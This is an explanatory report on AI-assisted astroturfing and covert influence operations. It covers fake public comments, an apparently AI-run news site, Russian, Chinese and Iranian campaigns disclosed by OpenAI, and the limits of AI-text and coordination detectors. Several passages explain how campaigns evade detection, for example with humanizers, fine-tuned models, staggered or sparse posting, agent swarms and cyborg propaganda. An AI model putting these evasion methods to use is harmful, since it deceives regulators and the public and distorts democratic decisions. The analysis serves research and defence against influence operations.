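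GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints the newspaper's investigation. The headline attributes the comments to AI, but the article says it is not clear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's website offers AI help with writing varied letters, though its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied using such tools in this campaign. In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, a Sierra Club campaigner told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of the denial, but neither man has offered proof.

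The supposed senders' consent matters more than whether a model wrote the comments. The district's staff contacted 172 of these people. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent a comment and three said they knew nothing about it.

These replies are good evidence that some comments were false, although a person who clicked a button months earlier might have forgotten. They are of almost no use for estimating how many were false. Among the 172 people, the number who knew nothing could be anywhere from three to 170. Even if the five had been a random sample of all the senders, the true share could plausibly lie between 15% and 95%. They probably were not, because someone who is angry about the misuse of their name has more reason to reply, while someone who has never heard of the district may take its message for a scam. To estimate the share to within about ten percentage points, the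 staff would need around 100 replies, which would mean contacting some 3,400 people at the same response rate.

The staff also noticed that one email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted, and that several messages in different people's names came from a single CiviClick address. Neither proves forgery. A badly addressed template would explain the misplaced thanks, and a platform that sends email on behalf of real supporters could easily send many of their messages from one address.

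Clevinger said that CiviClick contacted more than half a million people in the region from its "database of advocates". That is about one message for every 25 people contacted, which is believable if many of them had joined campaigns before. But Klink also recalled the company promising him "these are the results that we guarantee". A contractor that guarantees a number has the same incentive to make up a shortfall as the lead generators had in 2017. CiviClick's records of whom it contacted and who responded could show whether it did so.

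In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named on them had not sent them. CiviClick had helped produce the emails. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people disowned comments opposing air-quality rules. Those comments came from a campaign run by Speak4, another firm that advertises its use of AI. Takemura notes that the comments in such cases may or may not be AI-generated.

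It is also unclear whether the emails changed the South Coast vote. People inside the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said in a sponsored magazine article that CiviClick's platform "made the ultimate difference". Klink sells campaigns like this one, so he had a reason to exaggerate. He later told the newspaper that the emails were part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. Southern California Gas and its allies had encouraged some of that opposition by urging mayors to write letters and pass resolutions.

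The board also faced a legal threat. In 2023, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings, and in the weeks before the South Coast vote, a US attorney, Bill Essayli, warned that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the opponents worried about the cost of new appliances and wiring. The rules would have passed if two board members had changed sides, and either the emails or the prospect of a federal lawsuit could have swayed them.

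Environmental groups have asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. There was no formal investigation when Takemura wrote after the district's March 2026 board meeting. At that meeting, Nastri said the agency was considering a "more aggressive" way to verify the comments.

### A news site without reporters

The evidence of AI's role is much better for *The Wire by Acutus*, an anonymous American news site that launched on 29 December 2025. In April 2026 a "Michael Chen" at Acutus emailed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, to ask for comments on an AI bill in Tennessee, and offered to interview him only in writing. Model Republic could find no reporter of that name connected with the site, according to its article *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*. By then the site had published 94 articles without a byline or a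 named editor.

Model Republic ran all 94 through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified 69% as wholly AI-written and another 28% as partly so. The site's code is more convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on a detector's accuracy. Anyone who opened the site could download part of its editing software along with the page. The software had a box for background that the AI should use in "writing the story", another for questions that "the AI interviewer" should ask, and a button marked "Generate Story Draft".

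The site's story database was also public and recorded how each article was made. An automated reviewer checked each draft for style, quotations and sources, and somebody then accepted or rejected its corrections. That person typically took 44 seconds to deal with all the corrections to an article and published it ten seconds later. For 42 of the 94 articles, the reviewer's overall verdict was still "needs_revision". The 44 seconds don't include the time someone spent choosing the topic and supplying the background, when a sponsor would have the most influence over an article.

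If Calvin had answered the email, Acutus could have quoted a real lawyer in an article that no journalist had written. Entergy's contractors paid people to deliver a prepared speech, whereas an AI interviewer could collect genuine remarks from people who think they are talking to the press.

The evidence about who is behind Acutus is less direct. Some of its articles attack critics of the AI industry. Model Republic reports that the site has links to Targeted Victory, which it describes as the firm at the centre of OpenAI's $125 million political operation. It also says that OpenAI's super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited sums to spend on elections, "appears to be funding" Acutus. That claim needs other proof, because the site's code can show how it makes articles but not who pays for them. Acutus also offers its articles free to other publishers. The number of articles it has produced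 does not show how many people read them.

### How OpenAI measures reach

OpenAI can see what its customers ask ChatGPT to do, so its reports on covert influence operations describe the operators' work in unusual detail. The company rates an operation's reach with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo designed in 2020 before he joined OpenAI. Ratings depend on where the material has spread, and a "breakout" happens when it reaches a new audience beyond where the operators put it.

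In the table, Brightcup, the hypothetical cup manufacturer, is trying to spread the claim that a cup fee would close local cafés.

| Category | How far the material has spread | Brightcup's claim |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no breakout | Fake residents repeat it in one Facebook group |
| Two | Several platforms with no breakout, or one platform with some | Fake residents also post it on X and Instagram, where real users ignore it |
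| Three | Several platforms, with breakout to real users | Real residents start sharing it on Facebook and X |
| Four | From social media into the established media | The local newspaper prints it as fact |
| Five | Prominent people repeat it | A famous chef repeats it on television |
| Six | It prompts an official response or other real-world action, or carries a call for violence | The council drops the fee because of it |

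The categories are ranked steps and don't measure audience size, so a claim that two million people saw on a single platform could rank below one that a small newspaper printed for 5,000 readers. A high rating also doesn't mean that anyone believed the claim. The scale suits campaigns that spread in public, but a sponsor who emails officials directly can skip the first five steps. If the South Coast emails did change the board's vote, they had the kind of effect that defines Category Six without first spreading in public.

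The scale is still useful for comparing OpenAI's cases over time. In *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), OpenAI rated none of its first five case studies above a Two. According to Michigan Public (2024), Nimmo said at the time that the operators had mixed AI-generated material with human work. Ratings for the operations OpenAI described in 2026 range from One to Five.

### Chinese accounts and American data centres

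The campaign OpenAI calls "Data Center Bandwagon" is the closest of these operations to the popular idea of AI astroturfing. Its operators posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI based this attribution on the operators' prompts and uploaded work reports, which outsiders can't check.

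One campaign used ChatGPT to write short comments in English, draw comic strips and add captions to pictures of power lines and data centres. One set of comics was about a power grid's capacity auctions, in which the grid pays generators to be available when demand peaks. Fake accounts on X posted the material beside links to real news stories. The operators also used ChatGPT to tidy lists of usernames for spreadsheets and polish reports, and asked it for code to log in to several platforms automatically.

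The operators also targeted Chinese people living abroad. They asked ChatGPT to insult Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", but it refused to write the inflammatory or personal attacks. In other messages, they posed as immigrant mothers, students and clerks to encourage a former Chinese police officer in the United States to criticise American policy. The officer, a real person with an audience, would then have delivered their message.

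People decided how to build and protect the accounts. One work report set out a plan for Facebook in which believable characters would post about daily life before turning to politics, accounts would support one another, and advertisements would add reach. The team would keep backup accounts and separate its activities so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. As written, the plan was more careful than anything the South Korean agents did.

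OpenAI found no evidence of "meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity. It did not separately rate Data Center Bandwagon, but rated a second Chinese campaign in the same report, "Tech and Tariffs", as Category One. Its operators asked for cartoons criticising American trade policy that showed President Trump but not China's leader. One operator described the accounts he ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for paid commenters. Most of the campaign's posts got little or no response.

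OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in casting suspicion on people who oppose them. However, its report calls the debate legitimate and says the operation does not appear to have shifted opinion. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) reports that independent researchers considered the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference thin. A campaign this small could do more harm after it is exposed than before, if officials use it to dismiss residents with real worries about their bills.

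### An institute made of copied papers

The International Burke Institute described itself as an "expert community" based in Israel. Its website listed well-known scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and it published a "sovereignty index" that treated Russia favourably. In August 2026 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that had promoted the institute and very likely originated in Russia.

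OpenAI found that its model had written neither the articles nor the reports on the institute's site, though Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, describes the operators as using ChatGPT to build the institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined 36 articles that the site had linked to experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong name. The site attributed a paper on migration policy to an Australian professor of food science and used her real photograph. Brandt writes that the institute also listed experts from her own organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, without their agreement.

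The model wrote posts for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram that advertised the institute's articles. Some of these posts were for accounts that posed as ordinary readers. The model also wrote replies to real Substack users, usually with a request to follow the institute. One operator used it to write German posts for a Telegram channel that attacked Ukraine and the German government. Another used it to design logos for a dozen such channels.

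The operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian, but one article on the website called Germany's former "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using a word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI thinks the most likely explanation is machine translation of a Slavic original. A good language model would probably have avoided the mistake, so using AI more might have made the institute harder to recognise as a fake.

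The institute's posts got few views and its own accounts had few subscribers, but the Telegram channels had about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. It also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not tell how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

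### Researchers who didn't know their employer

In October 2026 OpenAI described a Russian operation that had hired people to write papers for a research institute. The company called it "Dark Clark", after "Mia Clark", an invented person through whom the operators apparently ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, explains that the operators used the Clark identity to recruit researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work.

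OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research. The available evidence suggests its employees in Latin America did not know they were working for Russians. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) quotes the company calling the centre the most complex front it had disrupted in two and a half years.

The arrangement resembles the one the CIA had with the Congress for Cultural Freedom, except that the CIA relied on an insider who knew the secret. At the Social Research Center, an invented person filled that role, so nobody in Latin America needed to know the secret.

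The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unidentified superior, and also to translate and edit. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that ChatGPT also produced fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. Some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers and officials responded. But according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign material.

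The best-documented episode took place in Peru. The operators reported that in May 2026 they had emailed schools from an address that appeared to belong to Lima's education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose memory divides Ukrainians and Poles. Newspapers in Peru and Poland then ran stories about Ukrainian extremism in Peruvian schools, and some included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level.

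Much of this information comes from the operators themselves, who had reason to impress their superiors in their reports. OpenAI warns that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their claims need to be sorted by the evidence for each one.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Peruvian and Polish media published the stories about schools | OpenAI found the stories |
| A member of the European Parliament reacted | The reaction appears in some of the stories |
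| The centre published more than 60 articles | OpenAI identified them |
| The operators ran the centre through "Mia Clark", and its staff did not know | OpenAI's assessment |
| Some schools held the events and sent back photographs | The operators' reports |
| The operators were behind graffiti in Buenos Aires against Argentina's president, Javier Milei | The operators' reports; earlier accounts had linked it to a Russian network called Politology |
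| The operators belonged to Politology | OpenAI found possible links but could not settle it |

The first two rows alone justify a high rating, because the story reached newspapers in two countries and a politician responded to it. They don't prove that the operators caused the coverage, though OpenAI treats the story as a Russian fake. The rating also doesn't show that the Social Research Center had much influence. In the Peruvian episode, the operators relied on the authority of a real government office and on unsuspecting schools, and the centre had no documented part in it.

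Politology grew out of the organisation of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also founded the Internet Research Agency. Lautman cites a February 2026 investigation, based on leaked documents, that found Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over the network. If Dark Clark belongs to that network, some of the organisation's successors moved from running thousands of fake American personas to hiring real researchers.

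### Seven invented journalists

OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, also covers an Iranian operation, which OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines". The operators invented seven Western journalists and used their names to offer articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under these names between July 2025 and October 2026. The pace increased after war broke out between the two countries in 2026.

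ChatGPT improved the English of long articles, drafted the pitches to editors and helped with reports to superiors. The operators had to invent the journalists, choose the outlets and get past the editors. Some outlets did little screening. One of the seven posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site whose staff don't review such posts before publication. Other outlets were more valuable, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers, though only a fraction of them will have seen any given article.

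The campaign didn't need AI for volume, since seven people could have written its 100 articles at a rate of about one a month each. At 1,500 words per article, the full set comes to about 200,000 tokens, which would cost about $2 to write at the late-2026 price of GPT-6.1 Sol. Fluent English was probably more valuable to the operators than volume. Linvill, one of the DCWeekly researchers, told NPR that AI had helped them write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

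The invented journalists were less convincing outside their articles. "Ervin B. Hoskins" claimed to be an American freelance writer, but an editor who checked his social media could have seen that Instagram listed his account as based in Iran and that X showed his account connecting through an Android app from West Asia.

The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. This is the most useful comparison in its 2026 reports, because the articles and comments came from the same operators and model and covered broadly the same subject. The articles went to outlets that already had readers, whereas the comments had no existing audience and attracted few likes, views or replies. Nobody has measured whether the articles changed readers' opinions.

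OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a commercial firm running campaigns for hire, but could not identify the firm or its client.

### Where the human work went

The table compares the six main campaigns. The reach of the last four is OpenAI's own assessment.

| Campaign | What the model did | What people did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Coast emails | Unknown; CiviClick denies using AI | Planned two rounds of outreach to over half a million people, by CiviClick's account | More than 20,000 messages to one agency |
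| Acutus | Drafted and reviewed articles, and supplied an interviewer | Set topics and approved articles within a minute or so | Unknown |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Wrote comments, made images and helped with office work | Planned and ran fake accounts | No meaningful breakout |
| Burke Institute | Wrote promotional posts and designed logos | Built a website from copied papers and borrowed names | Low Category Three |
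| Bogus Bylines | Polished articles, drafted pitches and wrote comments | Placed articles with real outlets | Category Four for articles, Two for comments |
| Dark Clark | Wrote reports to superiors, translated, and produced some forgeries | Hired researchers and, by their own account, impersonated an education office | Category Five |

The two operations that had the widest reach relied on methods that long predate language models. They set up a front institution, employed people who did not know who the sponsor was, and placed stories in media that already had an audience. OpenAI concluded that both "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI had made parts of the work easier. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that efforts to place stories in established media seem to have reached more people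 than efforts that used fake accounts. OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed since 2024.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, found that campaigns using generative AI were producing material faster and on a larger scale than before. But a large supply of text was the least important thing the Russian and Iranian operators needed to get into a newspaper.

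The table may understate how much AI contributed, because OpenAI sees only what passes through its own models. Operators who used ChatGPT for reports may have written their articles with another company's model, or with one they ran on their own computers. Politology seems to have used more than one supplier. Lautman describes a July 2026 investigation that found invoices for both ChatGPT and Claude connected with the network's work in the Central African Republic, although nobody has linked those accounts to Dark Clark.

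The reports to superiors may also have affected the ratings. OpenAI's investigators learned from them which stories to look for, so they could easily trace a success once the operators had boasted about it. If an operation's staff had never described their work to ChatGPT, the investigators would have had no such list and could have missed much of the operation's reach.

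## Whether AI-assisted campaigns can still be detected

OpenAI could read what its customers typed into ChatGPT, but a public agency or a newspaper usually has only the messages a campaign sends. Those messages are now less revealing because AI can reword them with almost no effort, though other kinds of evidence have changed less.

| What exposed earlier campaigns | What language models change |
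|---|---|
| Repeated text | Every message can have its own wording. |
| Posts at the same moment | Software can spread posts over hours, as ordinary scheduling tools already could. |
| Names and accounts | Campaigns still need them, and stolen records or shared internet addresses can still link them. |
| People who deny sending a message | Real people can still deny it. Invented people can't, but an official may find nobody of that name at the address. |
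| Payments | Writing costs less, but influencers, account sellers and consultants still send bills. |
| Staff and insiders | Fewer people need to know, so fewer can talk. |

Repeated text is already a less reliable clue to coordinated campaigns in comments to US federal agencies. MinHash, a technique that compares short sequences of words, can find near-copies, but campaigns increasingly vary their wording enough to defeat it, sometimes with a language model. *DOCKET* (2026), a collection of comments to agencies for testing AI systems, calls detecting such rewrites an open problem.

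### How AI-text detectors work

If the messages no longer match one another, an agency can still run them through an AI-text detector, which scores each passage and labels it as AI-written if the score passes a threshold.

Some detectors measure how predictable the words are, because language models tend to choose words that other language models would also rate as likely. GPTZero, a commercial detector, measures both this predictability and how much it varies through the text. The free detector Binoculars compares the predictions of two related models. Pangram and Originality.ai, also commercial, are classifiers trained on large numbers of human and AI passages.

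The strongest general-purpose models can now detect AI-written text too. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models who had written each of some 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human ones. Pangram caught the same share and flagged no human text. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but a larger problem for detecting astroturfing is that the documents averaged 751 words, and most comments are much shorter.

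Length matters because each word adds only a little evidence. An average over 20 words swings more than an average over 200, just as the average height of five people varies more than that of 500. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out the consequence for detectors that average a score over all the words. Suppose a threshold wrongly flags a share α of human passages that are n₀ tokens long. If human text gets the same average score at every length, the share for passages of n tokens is

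1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33. At a quarter of the original length, the square root is one half, so the threshold is 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and 12.2% of human-written passages exceed it. A detector with a 1% error rate on 600-word essays could therefore wrongly flag about one in eight human-written comments of 150 words.

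Binoculars behaved much as the formula predicts. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of human passages of 200 tokens (about 150 words), it flagged 29% of those with 10 tokens. Two simpler detectors gave short human text lower scores, so they flagged little of it, but they also missed nearly all the short AI text. Even with a separate threshold for each length, the best of the three detectors caught only 59% of 200-token AI passages. Janga and Zhan recommend that a detector return no verdict when a passage is too short.

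### Error rates on short and edited text

Commercial detectors do much better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested them on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages by four language models. The ranges in the table cover the results for the four models.

| Text | Human text wrongly flagged: Pangram | GPTZero | AI text missed: Pangram | GPTZero |
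|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, about 460 words | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0–0.3% | 0–1.7% |
| Amazon reviews, about 80 words | 0.5% | 2.4% | 0–0.5% | 0.5–5% |
| Amazon reviews under 50 words | 1.9% | 3.0% | 0–1.5% | 1.5–13.4% |

A public agency would probably get worse results than these. For the full-length passages, the researchers set each detector's threshold to the value that worked best on the same texts. Product reviews also differ from political comments, and the generated texts were not written to imitate a particular person's style.

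The research group Epoch AI tested whether the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai could detect AI text that imitates a particular writer. It gave language models five passages by a known author and asked for a new one in the same style. The detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations, although they had caught almost everything the models wrote from a basic prompt. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages as AI, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All the passages were about 500 words long, so the test gives little idea of how well the detectors would detect imitated comments of 50 words.

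*When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) studied a case closer to astroturfing. The researchers had language models write 505,159 posts for Twitter on 11 controversial subjects, including abortion and Brexit. A classifier trained on similar posts recognised the standard models' posts with up to 99% accuracy. The researchers then retrained the models on as few as 800 ordinary tweets, which cost between 3 cents and $26 and took at most three hours. Accuracy fell sharply, and the posts were especially hard to detect without access to the retrained model. In a separate test with 250 people, readers who saw posts from a retrained model were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The models date from 2024 and some of the detectors are older, but a propagandist could easily use the same method on newer models.

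Editing can lead detectors to flag human writing and miss AI writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human-written research abstracts after a language model had lightly edited them, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. But the detectors caught fewer than 4% of model-written texts after a "humanizer", a tool that disguises AI text, had reworked them. Honest writers who used AI to tidy their prose were therefore more likely to be flagged than people who set out to deceive. Some humanizers work less well, and Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught most passages rewritten by one called StealthGPT.

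### A false-positive rate applied to 20,000 comments

Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments, about as many as the South Coast air regulator did, and checks them with an AI-text detector whose maker states a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the detector would flag about 200 comments even if people had written all of them.

The share of flags that are correct depends on p, the share of comments that are AI-written, as well as on the detection rate T and the false-positive rate F:

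pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

| AI-written comments | Real false-positive rate | AI comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 190 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 950 | 950 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 12.2% | 950 | 2,318 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,500 | 100 | 1% |

A detector's real false-positive rate can easily be higher than the stated one. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of human text from standard test collections, then found higher false-positive rates on ordinary web pages. The errors clustered on particular websites, apparently because of the sites' page templates. Errors could cluster in comments too. If a detector misjudges a trade union's form letter, it will probably misjudge every copy, wrongly flagging comments from thousands of real members as AI-generated.

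An agency that knows its detector's error rates can estimate the total number of AI-written comments more reliably than it can judge any one of them. A detector that catches 95% of AI text might flag 1,140 of the 20,000 comments, or 5.7%. If its false-positive rate is 1%, the estimated share of AI text is (5.7 − 1) / (95 − 1), or 5%, which is 1,000 comments. If the false-positive rate is 5%, the estimate falls to about 160 comments. The agency could measure this rate by running the detector on comments it received before 2020, ideally of similar length and on similar subjects.

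### Real citizens use AI too

Even a perfect AI detector would show only how a comment was written, not whether the person named on it agreed to send it. In 2017, LCX attached prewritten comments to stolen names, and a detector would have passed those comments as human. It would also flag a letter from a real citizen who struggles with written English and asked a chatbot for help. Schroeder and colleagues, who warn about malicious AI agents, accept that AI tools could help more people take part in politics if users disclosed them and didn't impersonate anyone.

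Political candidates also use AI to write under their own names. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) studied 12,977 candidates for American offices from 2023 to 2025 in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*. Pangram classified 7.6% of nearly 30,000 samples from the candidates' websites, emails and posts as at least partly AI-written. A search of the websites found only one disclosure of AI use. This isn't astroturfing, because readers know whose campaign is speaking. But an investigator who treated AI text as a sign of fakery would have suspected many of these campaigns.

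Much political text is also too short to check. The study excluded every sample under 70 tokens, the detector's minimum, and the remaining posts on X averaged only 125 tokens.

Models can sometimes identify where a text's ideas came from as well as who wrote its sentences. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to a human 99% of the time when an AI had written or polished a text from a person's ideas. This could help distinguish a resident's own argument, tidied up by a chatbot, from one the chatbot generated, but it would not distinguish a resident's argument from a sponsor's, because the consultants who draft talking points are also human.

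### Patterns across many messages

A single comment flagged as AI-written is weak evidence, but many from the same few accounts can be strong evidence. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of human posts. If its errors were independent, the chance that it would flag at least eight of a real person's ten posts would be about two in a billion. In practice they aren't, because a detector that wrongly flags one post will often flag others by the same person in the same style. An investigator therefore needs further signs, such as several accounts taking up the same subject within an hour.

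*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) combines these signs. Its method scores each message with an AI-text detector, then looks for concentrations of high scores by user, period and topic. Grimme tested it by placing messages written by GPT among real social media posts. The strongest detector was based on RoBERTa, a small language model that researchers often train for classification, and the combined method recovered clear patterns from the artificial campaigns.

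Grimme then applied the method to posts about the 2024 American presidential election and found growing amounts of AI-generated text and coordinated activity. This result is harder to interpret because nobody knows which of the real accounts belonged to a campaign. Genuine supporters also use AI, and many write about the same event on the same day. The method also depends on its text detector, and tests by Dawkins and colleagues suggest that retraining a model could make a RoBERTa classifier much less effective against it.

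In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested ways of finding coordination without judging whether text is AI-written. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, posted in 2025 during the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran. They then added five to 20 fake channels and had a language model write all their posts. Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that promoted an invented story.

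Each percentage in the table is the chance that a fake channel looked more suspicious than an ordinary one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Where it works | Where it fails or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: 100% | Reworded posts: 36–53% |
| Same link within an hour | Posts with a shared link: 100% | Posts without a link: no use |
| Posts in the same two minutes | Posts within five minutes of each other: 95–97% | Posts spread over six hours: 42–54% |
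| Overlapping words | Reworded stories with distinctive names: 86–93% | Vague rumours: 74–80% |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day: 100% | One vague post a day: 87–94% |

Software compares meanings by turning each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists even in different languages. The researchers counted the matches between two channels and divided by √(n₁n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts from each. Two channels with 100 posts each and 20 matches would score 0.2. Without the division, large news channels looked more suspicious than the campaign because they covered the same events.

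This method found the busy campaigns even when half the fake channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Despite the 87–94% figure for quieter campaigns, an analyst who examined the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake. The others were ordinary channels that resembled one another, many because they relayed the same news sources. In the hardest case, a threshold low enough to catch eight of ten fake channels would also have flagged about 17% of the ordinary ones, or roughly 30.

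Those errors were uneven. The method flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. Some groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a platform that acted on the results automatically would have silenced some political communities far more than others.

A real search would be harder, because fake channels made up a much larger share of the test than they would of all Telegram. Real operators can also use accounts with years of history, while those in the test had two weeks. On the other hand, the quiet campaign escaped detection by promoting its story a quarter as often. A sponsor could try to make up the lost volume with more channels, but the researchers didn't test a larger quiet campaign.

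### Swarms of AI agents

Schroeder and colleagues expect AI agents to avoid leaving traces of coordination with much less effort than human workers. They define a malicious swarm as a group of agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied language, adapt to people's reactions, and work across platforms with little supervision. Agents could post at different times, use slang suited to each community, and drop tactics that attract suspicion. Their operators could train them to copy the statistical patterns of a real grassroots movement.

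The argument is plausible, and the Telegram experiment supports the part about varied wording and timing. But the agents still have to promote the sponsor's message. If they do so often, their posts will share a meaning, which is what exposed the busy campaigns. An adaptive swarm might learn how often it can post without being detected, but only if it can tell what the platform's detectors have flagged.

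Researchers have begun to simulate influence campaigns run by AI agents. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), some agents played ordinary users and others played propagandists. The more the propagandists knew about their operation, the more they coordinated, without any human direction. So agents may leave traces of coordination even when no one tells them to coordinate, unless their operator finds a way to prevent it.

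Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran a simulation with 100 AI-run channels modelled on real ones. Even the meaning-based method, which had easily found the same kind of reworded campaign among real channels, did little better than chance at picking out the fake ones. This was mostly because of the simulated background, so the result isn't strong evidence that swarms are undetectable. The ordinary AI-run channels wrote such similar posts that their typical suspicion score was about 40 times that of real channels. Real platforms could have the same problem if people use AI to write more of their posts.

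Some ordinary channels in the simulation also picked up the campaign's story and restated it, and the detector flagged several of them. A similar mistake would be to flag a resident who sincerely came to agree with Brightcup, the hypothetical cup manufacturer, after reading a post by one of its fake neighbours.

The largely autonomous Iranian and Chinese campaigns of 2026 produced crude results. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) concludes that the components of a swarm are emerging, but that there is no proof yet that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

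### Cyborg propaganda

A sponsor can avoid fake accounts altogether by supplying AI-written posts to real supporters. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call this "cyborg propaganda" and describe how it works:

1. An organiser sends an instruction through an app, such as to oppose a tax bill.
2. A language model writes a different post for each user, based on that person's background and earlier posts.
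3. The user approves the post with a tap or two and publishes it from a personal account.
4. The system tracks reactions and adjusts the next instruction.

The best-documented example is LogiVote, a platform that writes a unique comment for each user to post. Kunst and colleagues cite reporting that confirmed LogiVote clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. They also cite leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that profiles political targets and generates propaganda. Those documents are weaker evidence for this method, because profiling and mass-produced text don't require real supporters.

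Few of the usual checks would work. The accounts belong to real people, so a search for fake identities finds nothing. If an official telephones an account holder, that person will truthfully say that they sent the message. The wording varies, and the app can stagger the posts. Platform rules may not cover this either. Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*, found that Meta, which owns Facebook, had narrowed its definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, so some activity the definition once covered can now stay online. They also point out that pages sharing the same links at the same time may be coordinating without being inauthentic.

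As with form letters, this counts as astroturfing if the organiser hides its role. A union that openly gives its members an AI tool for writing letters is doing ordinary organising.

Kunst and colleagues describe a concept and report no experiment. The closest test is a version of the Telegram campaign in which each fake channel restated a claim in the style of a real channel. Comparing the meanings of posts exposed the campaign at four posts a day but not at one. Real supporters would be even harder to detect, because their accounts have genuine histories and they may also discuss the subject unprompted.

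However, cyborg propaganda brings back the risk that insiders will expose the campaign. If 5,000 people receive an instruction, any of them can take a screenshot, and a journalist or opponent may be able to join them. Committed supporters have less reason to talk than Entergy's paid actors did, but there are far more of them.

### Tracing text to its author or AI provider

AI has also created new ways to expose a campaign. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from eight other developers' models, none of the models they tested named the right company more than 35% of the time. Investigators who know the company know whose records might help, but they can't identify a campaign from that alone, since millions of people use the same models.

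The same researchers tested whether models could name human authors. Given a single comment by a very active Reddit user, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the username 69% of the time. This technique could reveal that a prolific political consultant had written letters for several supposed residents. It would work less well on an unknown temporary worker, because accuracy depended on how much of the person's writing the model had probably seen in training. It also endangers honest people who comment anonymously because they fear their employer or government.

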